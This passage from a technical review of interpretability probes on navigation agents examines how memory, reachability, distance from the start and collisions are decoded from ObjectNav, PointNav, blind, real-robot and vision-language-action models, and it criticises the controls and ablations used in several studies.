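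Fewer premature stops would also explain these numbers. An ObjectNav episode ends as soon as the agent issues its stop command, even if it has stopped at a vase instead of a bowl. An edit that made the agent less likely to stop would prevent some of these failures and lengthen the episodes. The edit could have this effect if the reachability units also contribute to the "done" score. Targets often stand on furniture, so units with high activations near furniture could plausibly have come to contribute to that score.

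*A General Purpose Supervisory Signal for Embodied Agents* shows how strongly premature stops can affect success. It compares three agents in RoboTHOR, all trained with reinforcement learning. Two were also trained with the graph-matching objective, one using a graph of everything observed so far and the other using a graph of only the objects currently in view.

| Training | Success | SPL | Average steps | False stops |
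|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 41.0% | 0.280 | 193 | 45.0% |
| With the full graph | 53.4% | 0.328 | 245 | 14.9% |
| With currently visible objects only | 34.8% | 0.261 | 126 | 60.6% |

The agent with the longest episodes succeeded most often, and the paper attributes its longer episodes to fewer false stops. From success and episode length alone, a reader might have concluded that it explored better. The comparison with the ablated agent is imperfect because this agent's SPL also rose, while the ablated agent's fell.

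Exploration and stopping can also change together. *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectNav* compares an agent rewarded for visiting new places with a second policy, trained alongside it, that was rewarded only for the ObjectNav task. The first had a success rate of 30.8% and an SPL of 0.076, while the second had 26.6% and 0.098. This is the same trade-off as in the ablation. The researchers plotted the ground covered over time and found that the second policy explored more slowly. It also often quit early with no goal in sight.

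Both measurements would be easy to add to iSEE. A researcher would start the intact and ablated agents from the same positions, count the distinct grid positions each visits in the first 100 steps, and record every stop command that ends in failure. If coverage rose and false stops stayed the same, the exploration account would be much more convincing.

Chance is another possible explanation. At a success rate of 45.8%, the standard error would be 1.6 percentage points even over 1,000 episodes. *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectNav* reports margins of about 2 points on its success rates, and removing its auxiliary training tasks one at a time changed success by no more than that margin. Dwivedi and colleagues do not report error bars, repeated runs or the number of evaluation episodes.

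Every unit number and every ObjectNav ablation in the study comes from a single trained agent, so the results can't show whether another ResNet agent, trained from a different random seed, would also succeed more often without its reachability units. Testing more episodes would only make the measurements of this one agent more precise.

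## Results for agents that go to a given point

The PointNav agents were much better at their task than the ObjectNav agents were at theirs. One reached its goal in 92.5% of validation episodes with an SPL of 0.755, and the other in 87.8% with an SPL of 0.712. In successful episodes, both had a path efficiency of just over 0.81. Because both agents performed well, the comparison with untrained agents is stronger than in ObjectNav, where only one did.

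The difficulty is that several concepts on the list are already in the position sensor's reading or are easy to work out from a few consecutive readings.

### Reading an input back out of memory

Dwivedi and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees that could predict the distance to the target from the hidden units of every PointNav agent, trained or untrained. We should expect this because the distance is an input to the agent, and even an untrained GRU briefly retains its inputs.

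The result is still useful as a test of the method. If the trees had failed here, the likely cause would have been an error such as misaligned labels, and a failure on any other concept would have meant very little. But the result is not evidence of learning or memory. The trained agents almost certainly use the distance to the goal, given their success rate on a task that requires them to stop within 0.2 m of a point that nothing in the room marks, but the probe adds no evidence for this.

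Walking distance would be a more informative label. Sadek, Bono and colleagues (2021) point out in *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots* that the sensor gives the straight-line distance and direction, while walls and narrow corridors can make the route much longer. Suppose the agent and the goal are directly opposite each other, each 1 m from a partition, and the only gap is 3 m to one side. The sensor reads 2 m, but the walk is 6.3 m. If trees predicted the walking distance better from a trained agent's hidden state than from the sensor reading alone, the agent would have added information from its images or memory.

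### Free floor in front and behind

Reachability could also be predicted from the untrained agents, so it doesn't need to be learned in this task. It had seemed to be learned in ObjectNav, where the trained ResNet agent gave much better predictions than its baseline of whether the spot straight ahead was reachable.

In tests that removed one sensor at a time, the trees predicted reachability best in front of the agent when it had only vision. When it had only the position sensor, they predicted reachability best behind the agent, because it had just come from there.

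A few readings of the goal's distance and direction are enough to infer that a nearby spot is free. Suppose the goal is directly ahead and the distance to it goes from 3.00 m to 2.75 m to 2.50 m. The agent has taken two forward steps, so it must be possible to stand 0.5 m behind it. An untrained GRU can retain these readings because its last four inputs make up most of its hidden state. Predicting whether spots on the larger circles, four and six grid steps away, are free requires a slightly longer memory or the assumption that free floor tends to continue.

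The trees' score for the floor behind the agent may depend on something even simpler than recent positions. That floor can be blocked only after a turn, for example when the agent walks up to a wall and turns around, so trees that only detected recent turning would do quite well. A researcher could check this by scoring the trees only on time steps that follow a turn, where a good prediction requires knowing what the agent turned away from.

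The vision-only pattern resembles the one in ObjectNav, where the scores were also weakest behind the agent. The ObjectNav agent has no position sensor, and apparently neither agent keeps much record of the floor it has crossed when it has only images. But the vision-only test isn't quite a fair measure of what the PointNav agent could remember from images. That agent learned to navigate with a reliable sensor, so it had little need to track its movements by sight, and the noise that replaced the sensor may also have disturbed its memory.

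### Distance from the start

The trees could predict an agent's distance from its starting point only if the agent had been trained and its position sensor was on. Among the PointNav results, this is the best evidence that agents learned to store something in memory through training.

It requires memory because no single sensor reading contains it. Let $d_0$ be the distance to the goal at the start, $d_t$ the distance now, and $\beta_t$ the angle at the goal between the direction of the starting point and the direction of the agent. The distance from the start is then

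$$
s_t = \sqrt{d_0^2 + d_t^2 - 2\,d_0 d_t\cos\beta_t}
$$

Suppose the goal was 4 m away at the start and is 3 m away now. The agent is 1 m from the start if it has walked straight towards the goal, but 7 m from the start if it has gone around to the far side. To work out its distance from the start, the agent has to retain the initial distance $d_0$ for the whole episode and keep track of how the direction to the goal has changed. An untrained GRU loses the first reading almost immediately, so the baseline was bound to fail on these long routes.

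The results also count against two simpler explanations. The trees were probably not using the current distance to the target as a stand-in, because that distance was also available in the untrained agents and wasn't enough there. They were probably not using elapsed time either, because a trained GRU could count steps without a position sensor, yet the prediction failed when noise replaced the sensor. The evidence against elapsed time is weaker, because the noise could have upset a step counter.

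The trees might still reach this score if the agent stored only $d_0$ and $d_t$ and did not track the angle, since the difference between the two roughly indicates the distance from the start. Training trees on just those two numbers would show how well they predict that distance. If trees trained on the hidden state did no better, there would be no evidence that the agent keeps track of where its starting point is.

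### Unit 311 barely moves

Unit 311 was first in the SHAP ranking for distance from the start. Its variance was $4.9 \times 10^{-9}$, so its standard deviation was about 0.00007, though its value can range from −1 to 1.

A short calculation, which is not from the study, gives an idea of what the agent could do with such a signal. If the policy layer gives unit 311 a weight of 1, a change of one standard deviation in the unit shifts a movement's score by

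$$
1 \times 0.00007 = 0.00007
$$

and the odds of that movement by 0.007%. A probability of 0.5 would become 0.50002. To shift the odds by 10%, the weight would have to be around 1,360. Even if 50 units varied this little and all pushed the same movement in the same direction with weights of 1, the score would change by only 0.0035.

Because trees are insensitive to scale, the probe can use a signal that is too small to have much effect on the policy layer. Fixing unit 311 at its average would barely change the movement scores, so the most important unit for the probe would be one of the least important for the agent's next movement.

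Very large weights in the GRU could still amplify the signal, and the unit might vary more on routes the agent chooses for itself than on the recorded ones.

Saturation may explain how a nearly constant unit can carry information about distance. The tanh function flattens out near 1, so when its input rises from 5 to 6, its output rises only from 0.99991 to 0.99999. A saturated unit can therefore have a large, informative input and still output almost the same value at every step. If unit 311 is saturated, its average output should be very close to 1 or −1.

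Other units may carry the distance from the start in a form that the agent can use. Training new trees on rounded activations would test this. If they scored as well as before, unit 311 would just have been a convenient copy. If they scored much worse, the hidden state would contain the distance only in a form that the agent can't use.

### Six units with two roles

The ablation at first seems to contradict this. In the SimpleConv agent, the researchers fixed 50 of the top units for distance from the start at their average values, and the agent's success rate dropped to nearly zero. On its own, this would suggest that a PointNav agent can't navigate without knowing how far it has come, which would be surprising because nothing in the task depends on the starting point once the agent has a current reading of where the goal is.

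Dwivedi and colleagues traced the collapse to six of these units, including unit 406. All six were also important for the distance to the *target*. An agent that loses track of this distance can't tell when to stop, and in PointNav, stopping in the wrong place is a failure. We would therefore expect damage to target information to cause a near-zero success rate, even if the agent never uses its distance from the start.

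An overlap of six units could easily be due to chance. If the list for target distance also had 50 units, two such lists drawn at random from 512 units would share 4.9 on average. Some overlap would also make sense because the formula for distance from the start includes the current distance to the target. Units that carry information about target distance therefore help the trees predict distance from the start, even if the agent doesn't use them for that purpose.

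The agent could still be using its distance from the start to some extent. A fuller test would hold only the six shared units at their averages, then only the other 44. If holding the six caused the collapse and holding the 44 had hardly any effect, there would be no sign that the agent needs the distance from the start. If holding the 44 also reduced performance more than holding 44 comparable random units, the original interpretation would regain some support.

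The published abstract lists "progress from the initial spawn location" among the things iSEE found. This is a fair description of what the trees could decode from trained agents, but the ablation provides no good evidence that the agents act on this information.

### Reachability units and units without a concept

Removing the reachability units had almost no effect on the PointNav agent, but the agent may still need to know about obstacles. Reachability can be decoded even from untrained agents with random weights, so the information is probably spread over most of the hidden state, and switching off a small part of the 512 units leaves plenty of copies. The agent also has two independent sources for it, the camera and the position sensor.

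Retraining the trees on the units that were left would show whether the ablation had removed the information at all.

The study also reports SPLs of 0.714, 0.659 and 0.314 for units tied to none of the concepts it examined. The highest is about the same as the SPL of the weaker intact agent, and the lowest is less than half of it. The concepts therefore leave out something the agent needs, which might be a quantity nobody thought to label, such as the direction of the path around a wall.

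There are also simpler explanations for the unassigned units. A unit that ranks just below the cut-off for target distance counts as unrelated to any concept, even though it may hold much of the information about that distance. Other units may keep the GRU's memory stable without representing anything in the room. Before looking for new concepts, it would be sensible to train trees on only the unassigned units and test how well they predict the existing concepts.

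### Do these agents need their cameras?

In an appendix, Dwivedi and colleagues claim that PointNav agents rely less on their colour images. The sensor tests are not enough to establish this, because they measure what trees can decode on a fixed route rather than what the agent uses. Degrading the images while the agent steers itself would test the claim more directly.

Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) did this in *RobustNav* with similar agents, which have a convolutional encoder and a GRU and were also trained in AllenAct. They tested each agent on about 1,100 episodes in 15 simulated apartments not seen in training. The PointNav agents kept their position sensor throughout, and any depth images stayed clean. The table gives success rates, at the worst severity for each kind of damage that comes in levels.

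| Damage to the colour image | PointNav, colour only | PointNav, colour and depth | ObjectNav, colour only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 98.5% | 31.1% |
| Low light | 94.4% | 99.5% | 10.8% |
| Motion blur | 95.7% | 99.4% | 10.6% |
| Cracked lens | 82.1% | 95.7% | 7.2% |
| Defocus blur | 75.9% | 99.1% | 5.0% |
| Speckle noise | 67.4% | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| Half the field of view | 42.5% | 89.1% | 9.8% |
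| Dirt and water on the lens | 33.6% | 98.9% | 6.8% |

The comparison between tasks supports the claim. For every kind of damage, the ObjectNav agent lost a larger share of its successes than the PointNav agent with the same kind of camera. In low light, for example, the ObjectNav agent lost 65% of its successes, while the PointNav agent lost less than 5%.

But the first column is hard to reconcile with the stronger idea that PointNav agents rely *little* on vision. With a dirty lens, the agent failed two-thirds of the time, even though it was always given the goal's exact location. The dirt hardly affected the agent with a clean depth camera, so PointNav agents can do without colour if they have another way to see the room. The agents in the 2022 study had only colour images.

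A bad image can also do more harm than no image. The agent may mistake drops on a lens for furniture and steer around them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that about 166,000 steps of further training with the dirty lens brought success back to 91.8%. Either the spattered images contained enough information to navigate by, or the agent learned to ignore them. In both cases, the original fall in success measures how much the trained agent relied on its images, not how much the task requires them.

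*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) trained PointNav agents with only a position sensor, in simulated copies of real houses. They succeeded in 95.1% of episodes, compared with 94.0% for an agent from earlier work that had a depth camera. Their SPL was 62.9%, against 83.0% for the sighted agent. Dividing SPL by success rate gives path efficiencies of 0.66 for the blind agents and 0.88 for the sighted one. These results suggest that agents can complete the task without vision, although vision helps them take shorter routes.

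How much an agent relies on vision depends heavily on the length of the route. *DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) reports that a blind agent did well over short distances, where it mostly had to turn towards the goal and walk straight. On routes of 20–25 m, its SPL was only 0.3, while an agent with a depth camera scored 0.95. A researcher who measured reliance on vision in small rooms could therefore easily underestimate it for a whole building.

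Removing the position sensor hurts performance more. The best colour-camera agent of Wijmans and colleagues had an SPL of 0.929 with the sensor. Without it, an agent trained for 100 million steps had an SPL of 0, and one trained for 2.5 billion steps had an SPL of 0.15. When a public challenge removed the sensor and added noise in 2020, the winner succeeded in only 28% of episodes, with an SPL of 0.21, according to Deitke and colleagues. The organisers later considered that version solved and discontinued it. This suggests that agents can eventually learn to use images to make up for a missing position sensor, though an agent that has the sensor has no need to learn this.

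Averages over whole episodes also don't show when an agent uses its camera. Sadek and colleagues studied this on a real LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with a colour and depth camera. Its network had a ResNet encoder and a GRU and was trained in simulation. They applied Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients of the network's output to estimate how sensitive the chosen movement is to each part of the input. The position reading's importance stayed fairly flat throughout an episode, while the camera's rose and fell.

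When the researchers put cardboard boxes in the robot's way, the importance of the depth image peaked when the boxes blocked the robot completely and it had to choose a way around. In a control episode with the same boxes in view but out of the way, the robot attended to them much less, except at one step where they might have been about to block it. On an L-shaped route, the robot ignored the depth image on the first straight stretch and used it to find the turn. It didn't use the camera to decide when to stop, which it can do from the distance reading alone.

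This would explain how an agent can seem to rely little on vision and still fail without it. If 90 of 100 steps go straight towards the goal, the position reading is enough for those 90, but a wrong choice at one of the others can leave the robot stuck behind a box. The evidence is thin, though, because there were only 21 test episodes and the plots show selected examples. Also, a gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change in the input, so a flat curve for the position sensor doesn't mean the agent could navigate without it.

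A larger study with a real robot suggests that the position estimate is the weaker input. Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, ran 262 real episodes with a fast-moving robot that had a colour camera, four depth sensors that gave range readings, and two estimates of its own position. In simulated tests, the robot's success rate held up well when they changed how it responded to commands, but was very sensitive to noise in the position estimate from its wheels. They didn't degrade the images in the same comparison, so the results don't show whether errors in vision or in position matter more.

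The same robot did depend on its colour images to some extent. Janny and colleagues report that randomly altering the images during operation, as in training, alone raised real-world success by about 15%. They mention this as an engineering detail and did not run a systematic ablation of their changes. Still, altering the images would have made no difference if the agent had not used them.

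## What other probes show in blind agents, real robots and robot foundation models

The 2022 study's boosted trees predicted collisions poorly from all four ObjectNav agents. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, however, a linear probe detected collisions with 98% accuracy in PointNav agents that had no camera. The two studies used different agents, inputs, labels and routes, so the gap does not mean that linear probes are better than trees.

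### Collisions without a camera

These blind agents use a three-layer LSTM as memory. Each layer has 512 hidden units and a second vector of 512 cell values that helps the LSTM keep information over many steps, so a probe receives 3,072 numbers. The agent's inputs are the goal's coordinates, its position and heading relative to the start, a signal that it is near the goal, and the last movement it chose. It has no collision sensor.

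The researchers recorded trained agents as they navigated on their own and fitted a logistic regression to a million time steps to predict whether the last movement ended in a collision. They then refitted the probe with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero and kept the 10 inputs with the largest weights, which still gave 96% accuracy. In a two-dimensional plot of those 10 values, the time steps form four clusters, one for collisions, one for successful forward moves and two for turns.

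The study compares the probe's 98% accuracy only with random guessing, at 50%. Accuracy can be high just because collisions are rare, so an AUC would be easier to interpret. However, the separate cluster for collisions suggests that the probe does detect them.

An untrained control is also missing for collisions, although the study has one for maps. The agent's inputs almost give the answer away. If $a_t$ is the chosen movement and $p_t$ the position before it, then

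$$
\text{collision at step } t \iff a_t = \text{forward} \;\text{ and }\; \lVert p_{t+1} - p_t\rVert < 0.25\text{ m}
$$

Even an untrained LSTM briefly retains its last inputs. But the distance between two positions is a nonlinear function of their coordinates, so a linear probe can recover it only if the network has already done part of the calculation. Only the missing control, the same probe on an untrained network, could show how much of that calculation random weights do by chance.

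Several differences could explain why collisions were readable here and not in the ObjectNav agents:

| | Blind PointNav agents | ObjectNav agents of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a collision in the inputs | Last movement and exact position | An image that hardly changes |
| Other evidence of walls | None | Camera |
| Timing of the label | After the next observation | Possibly one step too early |
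| Routes | The agent's own, mostly along walls | Human routes with deliberate collisions |
| Time steps for training the probe | 1,000,000 | About 28,000 |

The inputs are probably the most important difference. An ObjectNav agent receives only two nearly identical images and no information about which movement was attempted on the human route.

Whether an agent needs to find walls may matter too. The blind agents spend most of each episode near a wall, although their reward favours quick routes, because bumping into walls is their only way to find them. An agent trained in a single building with fixed coordinates learned the shortest routes and did not follow walls. Running the collision probe on that agent would be a good test of this, since it has the same sensors but little reason to look for walls.

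The timing explanation is the easiest to check, because anyone with the 2022 data could shift the collision labels by one row and retrain the trees in a few seconds.

A probe can also detect an event by its usual timing. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests for this problem in MolmoBot, a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. A linear probe of MolmoBot's activations determined with 91.3% accuracy whether the gripper was touching the target object. Because contact normally comes at a certain point in the task, the researchers moved the object into the gripper earlier than usual, or out of it during a grasp. The same probe still performed well above chance.

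The equivalent test for navigation would stop an agent on open floor with an invisible barrier. If a collision probe detected the collision, it could not be relying on the appearance of a nearby wall.

### Maps and shortcuts in blind agents

The same blind agents provide the strongest evidence in this literature that an agent's memory can contain something like a map. The researchers trained a decoder, a neural network that uses the agent's memory at the end of an episode to draw a floor plan of where the agent could stand. They scored the floor plan only within 2.5 m of the agent's path, and they tested on buildings that they had not used to train the agent or the decoder.

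The score, intersection over union (IoU), is the area marked on both the predicted and the true map, divided by the area marked on at least one of them. It averaged 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for an untrained agent that followed the same paths.

The untrained agent is a weak baseline here, because a random LSTM loses most of the information about a long route. A stronger control would give the decoder a list of the positions the agent had visited. The decoder has also learned what houses look like. When the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second, parallel wall, as in a corridor. It could therefore produce a fairly good map from a memory that stored only the route.

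A second experiment tests whether another agent can act on the stored information. After the first agent reached its goal, the researchers copied its final memory into a second blind agent, which then had to navigate from the same start to the same goal. They trained the second agent for this task but left the first unchanged. The second agent reached an SPL of 0.850, compared with 0.629 for the first.

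That comparison exaggerates the value of the memory. The researchers dropped the 5% of episodes in which the first agent had failed, and its SPL on the rest was about 0.66. Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with the memory of an untrained agent, scored about 0.72, which is within 13 points of the full result. The transplanted memory therefore adds about 13 points of SPL and 4 points of success rate.

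The effect is still large, and it was about the same when the second agent had to travel from the goal back to the start, where a stored list of movements would be less useful. Much of the gain came from leaving out detours. In a sample of 216 episodes, the researchers marked every stretch where the first agent had gone out and come back in a rough loop. They found at least one loop in 62% of the episodes, and the loops averaged 8.2 m in length.

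The second agent also left the first agent's path. In episodes where the first agent had been inefficient, the second was on average 0.32 m from the nearest point of the old path, and 0.55 m on return trips. An agent could stray this far by cutting corners, without a detailed plan of unexplored rooms.

The transplant is a very powerful probe because the second agent is trained. It shows that the memory contains information a network can learn to navigate by, but the first agent might use that information differently or not at all. To test how much the first agent relies on its memory, the researchers rebuilt the memory at every step from only the last $k$ observations. With $k = 1$, success fell to almost zero, and performance kept improving until $k$ reached about 1,000, or roughly 89 m of travel.

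Cutting off the history puts the agent in a situation it never encountered in training, which may explain part of the drop. But agents trained with a memory limit of 256 steps also did worse than agents with unlimited memory. The blind agents therefore use information from far back in the episode, whether or not they store it as a map.

The agents do not remember everything equally well. Another decoder estimated where the agent had been 100 steps earlier with an error of 1.0 m, compared with 3.2 m for a decoder that received the memory from a different episode. The decoder with the correct memory was less accurate for positions on detours, so a probe for past positions could get a poor average score from an agent that remembers the useful part of its route quite accurately.

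### Agents that can see may not need a map

When the researchers repeated the map experiment on a PointNav agent with a depth camera, the results were contradictory:

| Score for the decoded map | Trained agent with depth camera | Untrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 40.1% | 42.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 61.8% | 53.1% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on free cells and the accuracy on blocked cells. It can disagree with IoU because IoU rewards a decoder for marking too many cells as free. If 43% of the cells were free and a decoder marked every cell as free, its IoU would be 43%, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%, which is chance level. The second row is therefore some evidence that training added map information, but *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* concludes that the experiment is not convincing either way.

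The transplant was inconclusive because agents with depth cameras already take nearly optimal routes, so a second agent has little to improve. The researchers suggest that an agent builds a map only when the task has no easier solution. They add that a sighted agent might store a sparse network of places and use its camera for the details. This fits the 2022 results, in which the ObjectNav agent's memory contained little about the floor behind it.

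Janny and colleagues' results with a real robot seem at first to contradict this. The robot's memory is a two-layer GRU with 1,024 units per layer. Using simulated houses, they trained a network to predict from this memory which parts of a 3 × 3 m square around the robot were occupied. They then tested the network on their own building, both in simulation and with recordings from the robot. When they laid the predictions from many moments over the building's floor plan, the two matched well, even around doors and glass walls.

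Janny and colleagues show the accuracy as a picture, without an overall score, and do not compare the robot with an untrained network. The square is also small enough for the robot's current range readings to cover much of it. The predictions were worst in the blind spot of the robot's depth sensors. A robot that remembered the layout well could fill in that area from what it had seen a moment earlier, so the errors suggest the probe mostly recovers what the sensors are measuring now.

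Another experiment confirms that the range readings are important to the robot's performance. Janny and colleagues replaced each type of input in turn with data from other scenes and computed Shapley values to measure how much each input contributed to the success rate or SPL. The wheel-based position estimate and the range readings had by far the highest values. Colour images, the second position estimate and the previous command had much lower ones.

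A good control for the map probe would be training the same network on the current range readings alone. Until someone does this, the real-robot result is compatible with the unclear result for simulated agents with depth cameras. The real-robot probe predicted the layout right around the robot, while the probe for simulated agents predicted everything near a path that could be 30 m long.

### Erasing a robot's memory

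Janny and colleagues did not train a probe for the area that the robot had already explored. They inferred that its memory holds this information from what happened when they set all the hidden units to zero during real episodes:

| When they erased the memory | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 40% | 0.323 |
| Within 2 m of the goal (default) | 100% | 0.633 |
| Default, and every 30 seconds | 85% | 0.589 |
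| Default, and every 10 seconds | 80% | 0.599 |
| Default, and every 3 seconds | 75% | 0.559 |

They attribute the lower success rates to the robot forgetting which parts of the building it has tried and getting stuck. Path efficiency in successful episodes (SPL divided by success rate) supports this, at 0.63 for the default and about 0.75 with erasure every 3 seconds. The robot apparently failed on the difficult routes and handled the others as well as before.

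The sample is too small to say much about the intermediate rows. The table's caption lists 14 episodes, but success rates of 85% and 75% are impossible with 14. They would fit 20 episodes, where each episode changes the rate by 5 percentage points. The default robot also averaged 92.5% over four other rounds of 20 episodes, so its 100% in this table was probably luck. The drop to 75% is no longer clear evidence of harm when measured from 92.5%.

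Each memory erasure also changed the robot's inputs. The robot receives the goal's coordinates relative to where the episode started and has to work out from its own position where the goal is now. With an empty memory it would have lost track of this, so after each erasure Janny and colleagues gave the coordinates relative to the robot's current position. The test therefore combines a loss of memory with a new, simpler description of the goal.

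This may be why erasing the memory near the goal helped so much. Without the erasure, the robot tended to stop too early. An ablation that only compared runs with and without memory could have made the memory look useless or even harmful, when its effect depends on the stage of the episode.

At about three decisions per second, the robot in the table with a 3-second memory acted on at most nine or so observations at a time, yet it succeeded three times out of four. The blind agents, by contrast, kept benefiting from a longer history up to about 1,000 steps. This is indirect evidence that sensors which show the surroundings greatly reduce the need for a long memory, although the robots, buildings and distances also differ.

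One recorded episode gives a more specific hint that the robot registers failed attempts. People were blocking a door, so the robot looked for another route and ended up among glass panels. Its estimate of future reward fell below zero there and rose sharply as soon as it abandoned that route. This estimate comes from the hidden state, so the hidden state must have changed at that point, but a single episode cannot show what changed in it.

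### How far ahead the memory reaches

Probes can also test whether an agent's memory contains its next movements. Janny and colleagues collected 500,000 simulated episodes and fitted a separate linear model for each of the next 20 time steps, about six seconds, to predict the robot's position and heading from its current hidden state. In unseen houses, the average position error was 0.77 m. The robot could travel about 6 m in six seconds at its top training speed of 1 m/s.

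They consider this error low enough to indicate a short-term plan. A simpler explanation is that the hidden state contains the robot's current speed and direction, and most robots keep going the same way for a few seconds. They did not test this by comparing the probe with a prediction that extends the current motion in a straight line. In some plotted examples, however, the probe predicted a turn that the robot later made, which a straight-line prediction could not do.

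A second version of the probe had an error of only 0.44 m, but it also received the goal and the "previous action" as inputs. For a prediction 20 steps ahead, that action is the one the robot takes at step 19. The probe therefore receives part of the future it is supposed to predict, so the lower error is weaker evidence about the memory than it seems.

The blind agents gave a similar result over short distances. A decoder given an agent's memory predicted its position 10 steps ahead better than a decoder given memory from another episode. Much further ahead, its error in metres was no smaller, and it was especially large when the agent later turned back. The large errors make sense, because if an agent's memory already encoded that a path was a dead end, the agent would have no reason to take it.

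The Sokoban researchers changed the predicted plan to see whether the agent would follow the new one, but neither of these studies did. Janny and colleagues also saw the real robot head for passages that were visibly blocked, and report no evidence of correct long-term plans.

### Direction and distance in a maze agent

*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Li and Liu, 2025) compares an agent's memory with whole paths instead of one label at a time. The agent navigates random mazes of 10 × 10 cells, sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it, and has a GRU with 128 hidden units. When it reaches the goal, it returns to the start with its memory intact, so it can find a shorter route on the next attempt. In 10,000 new mazes, it reached the goal 96% of the time.

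Li and Liu turned each path into a 21 × 21 image that is brightest along the route. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for a weighted sum of the hidden units $h$ and a weighted sum of the image's pixels $r$ that rise and fall together as closely as possible:

$$
\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b}\; \operatorname{corr}\big(a^\top h,\; b^\top r\big)
$$

The method repeats this for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The first ten pairs all had correlations above 0.8.

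High values are not surprising when both sides have so many numbers to combine. For $n$ independent rows of pure noise, with $\alpha = 128/n$ and $\beta = 441/n$, the best pair in a large sample has a correlation of about

$$
\sqrt{\alpha(1-\beta)} + \sqrt{\beta(1-\alpha)}
$$

This is 0.89 for 1,000 rows and 0.32 for 10,000. The correlations therefore need testing on new mazes or against a random network, especially because neighbouring time steps are not independent.

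Li and Liu report correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 for a random network in their text, but their caption for the comparison figure describes strong correlations in the first few pairs and a rapid drop from the fourth onwards. The caption refers to a network whose hidden state they had partly fixed to produce the right actions. If the caption is right, the strong correlations in the first pairs could arise in any network that outputs the correct movements, and only the later pairs suggest that training added something.

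The claims about specific concepts rest on weaker evidence. Plots of the hidden states show rings. The direction of travel changes around each ring, and the distance to the goal sometimes changes from the inside to the outside. Related regions of the path images match patterns in the agent's memory, and Li and Liu infer from this that the agent encodes obstacles. But a path has to go around obstacles, so its image contains information about them even if the agent represents only its route. Separate probes for direction, distance and free cells, scored on new mazes, would distinguish these possibilities.

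Their intervention is more convincing. Normally the agent needed about 250 steps to settle on a good route. When they copied in the most strongly correlated parts of a hidden state from a successful run, it needed about 50, and randomising the rest of the memory made no difference. When they randomised the correlated parts instead, it again needed about 250.

Like the transplant in blind agents, this shows that a memory can contain a usable solution to a maze. It does not show that the agent fails without these parts of its memory, because 250 steps is its normal performance. According to the introduction, disturbing them doubles path length and halves success, but the reported results are only settling times.

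### One distance, two codes

All the distance probes so far produce one score for the whole range of distances, which can hide differences in accuracy between near and far targets. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* shows such a difference in MolmoBot, which picks up and places objects and so needs a rough distance while the gripper approaches and a precise one for the grasp. The researchers moved the target to different places in simulated houses and fitted separate linear probes for distances below 15 cm and from 15 to 70 cm. The typical errors were about 1.3 cm and 3.6 cm, respectively.

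They then repeatedly fitted a probe and removed the directions it used from the activations, as in amnesic probing. After they had removed 32 directions for far distances, the far probe's $R^2$, the proportion of variance it explains, fell from 0.84 to almost zero, while the near probe's was still 0.71. Removing the near directions instead affected the near probe much more than the far probe. The model therefore represents near and far distances in largely separate parts of its activations.

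The angle between the near and far probes also suggests that distance has two codes. The cosine between their weight vectors was 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. This is weaker evidence than the removal test, because two copies of the same probe, fitted to different halves of the data, had a cosine of only about 0.2. However, on artificial data with a single direction for distance, the near and far probes had a cosine above 0.9, so splitting the range does not by itself make one code look like two.

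A single probe could easily have missed the near code. Suppose distances are spread evenly from 0 to 70 cm and the probe has a typical error of 4 cm everywhere. Over the whole range it explains 96% of the variance:

$$
R^2_{\text{all}} = 1 - \frac{4^2}{70^2/12} \approx 0.96,
\qquad
R^2_{\text{near}} = 1 - \frac{4^2}{15^2/12} \approx 0.15
$$

Below 15 cm it explains only 15%, and a robot that relied on it would often miss the object. The overall score would look excellent, so researchers who looked only at that score would have no reason to search for a second code.

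The mistake would carry over to an ablation. If a researcher removed only the direction that the single probe found, the robot might approach the object clumsily but still grasp it. The grasp would then seem not to depend on distance, even though it depends on a code for distance that the probe missed.

Boosted trees are less likely to miss such a code, since they can use some units for far distances and others for near ones. The SHAP ranking could still hide it, because a unit that matters only in the last half metre may get a low average importance. In a PointNav agent, that unit could be the one that controls when the agent stops. Scoring and ranking the near and far rows separately would reveal it.

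In MolmoBot, the direction to the target doesn't have this structure. A single probe for it worked about as well at all distances as two separate ones. The researchers also repeated the distance analysis on recordings of real robot arms with MolmoBot and two other models, $\pi_{0.5}$ and MolmoAct2, and found near and far codes in all three. The recordings don't include the object's position, so the researchers used the distance to where the gripper eventually closed. The task here is reaching with an arm, so it is an open question whether navigation agents split distance in the same way.

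### Edits that the robot corrects

The same study also complicates the idea of writing a false value into an agent's memory. One part of MolmoBot processes images and text. Another part, the action expert, also receives the arm's joint angles and produces the movements. When the researchers changed the wrist angle encoded in the action expert by 20° or 40°, the robot turned its wrist in the opposite direction to the edit, by about a third of a degree for every degree of change.

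If the target wrist angle is 0° and the edit makes the robot represent its wrist as being at +20°, the robot will try to correct the apparent error by turning the wrist by −20°. When the researchers applied the edit at every step, the wrist ended up rotated in the direction opposite to the edit, by 1.0 to 1.3 times the edit's size.

Edits to the gripper, by contrast, changed its command directly. The researchers used gradients to find a change in the activations that would flip the gripper's command between open and close while leaving the arm's movements alone. About 70% of the variance in these edits lay along a single direction, although using that direction alone also moved the arm somewhat.

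A researcher cannot tell from a probe's accuracy whether a unit encodes an estimate of the robot's state or a command, so they have to work out in advance how changing the unit would affect behavior in each case. If a unit in a PointNav agent represents the goal as lying to the left, raising it should make the agent turn left. If the unit represents the agent's own heading as too far to the left, raising it should make the agent turn right. A researcher who expected a left turn in both cases might mistake the right turn for a failed edit, although it would be good evidence that the agent uses the unit.
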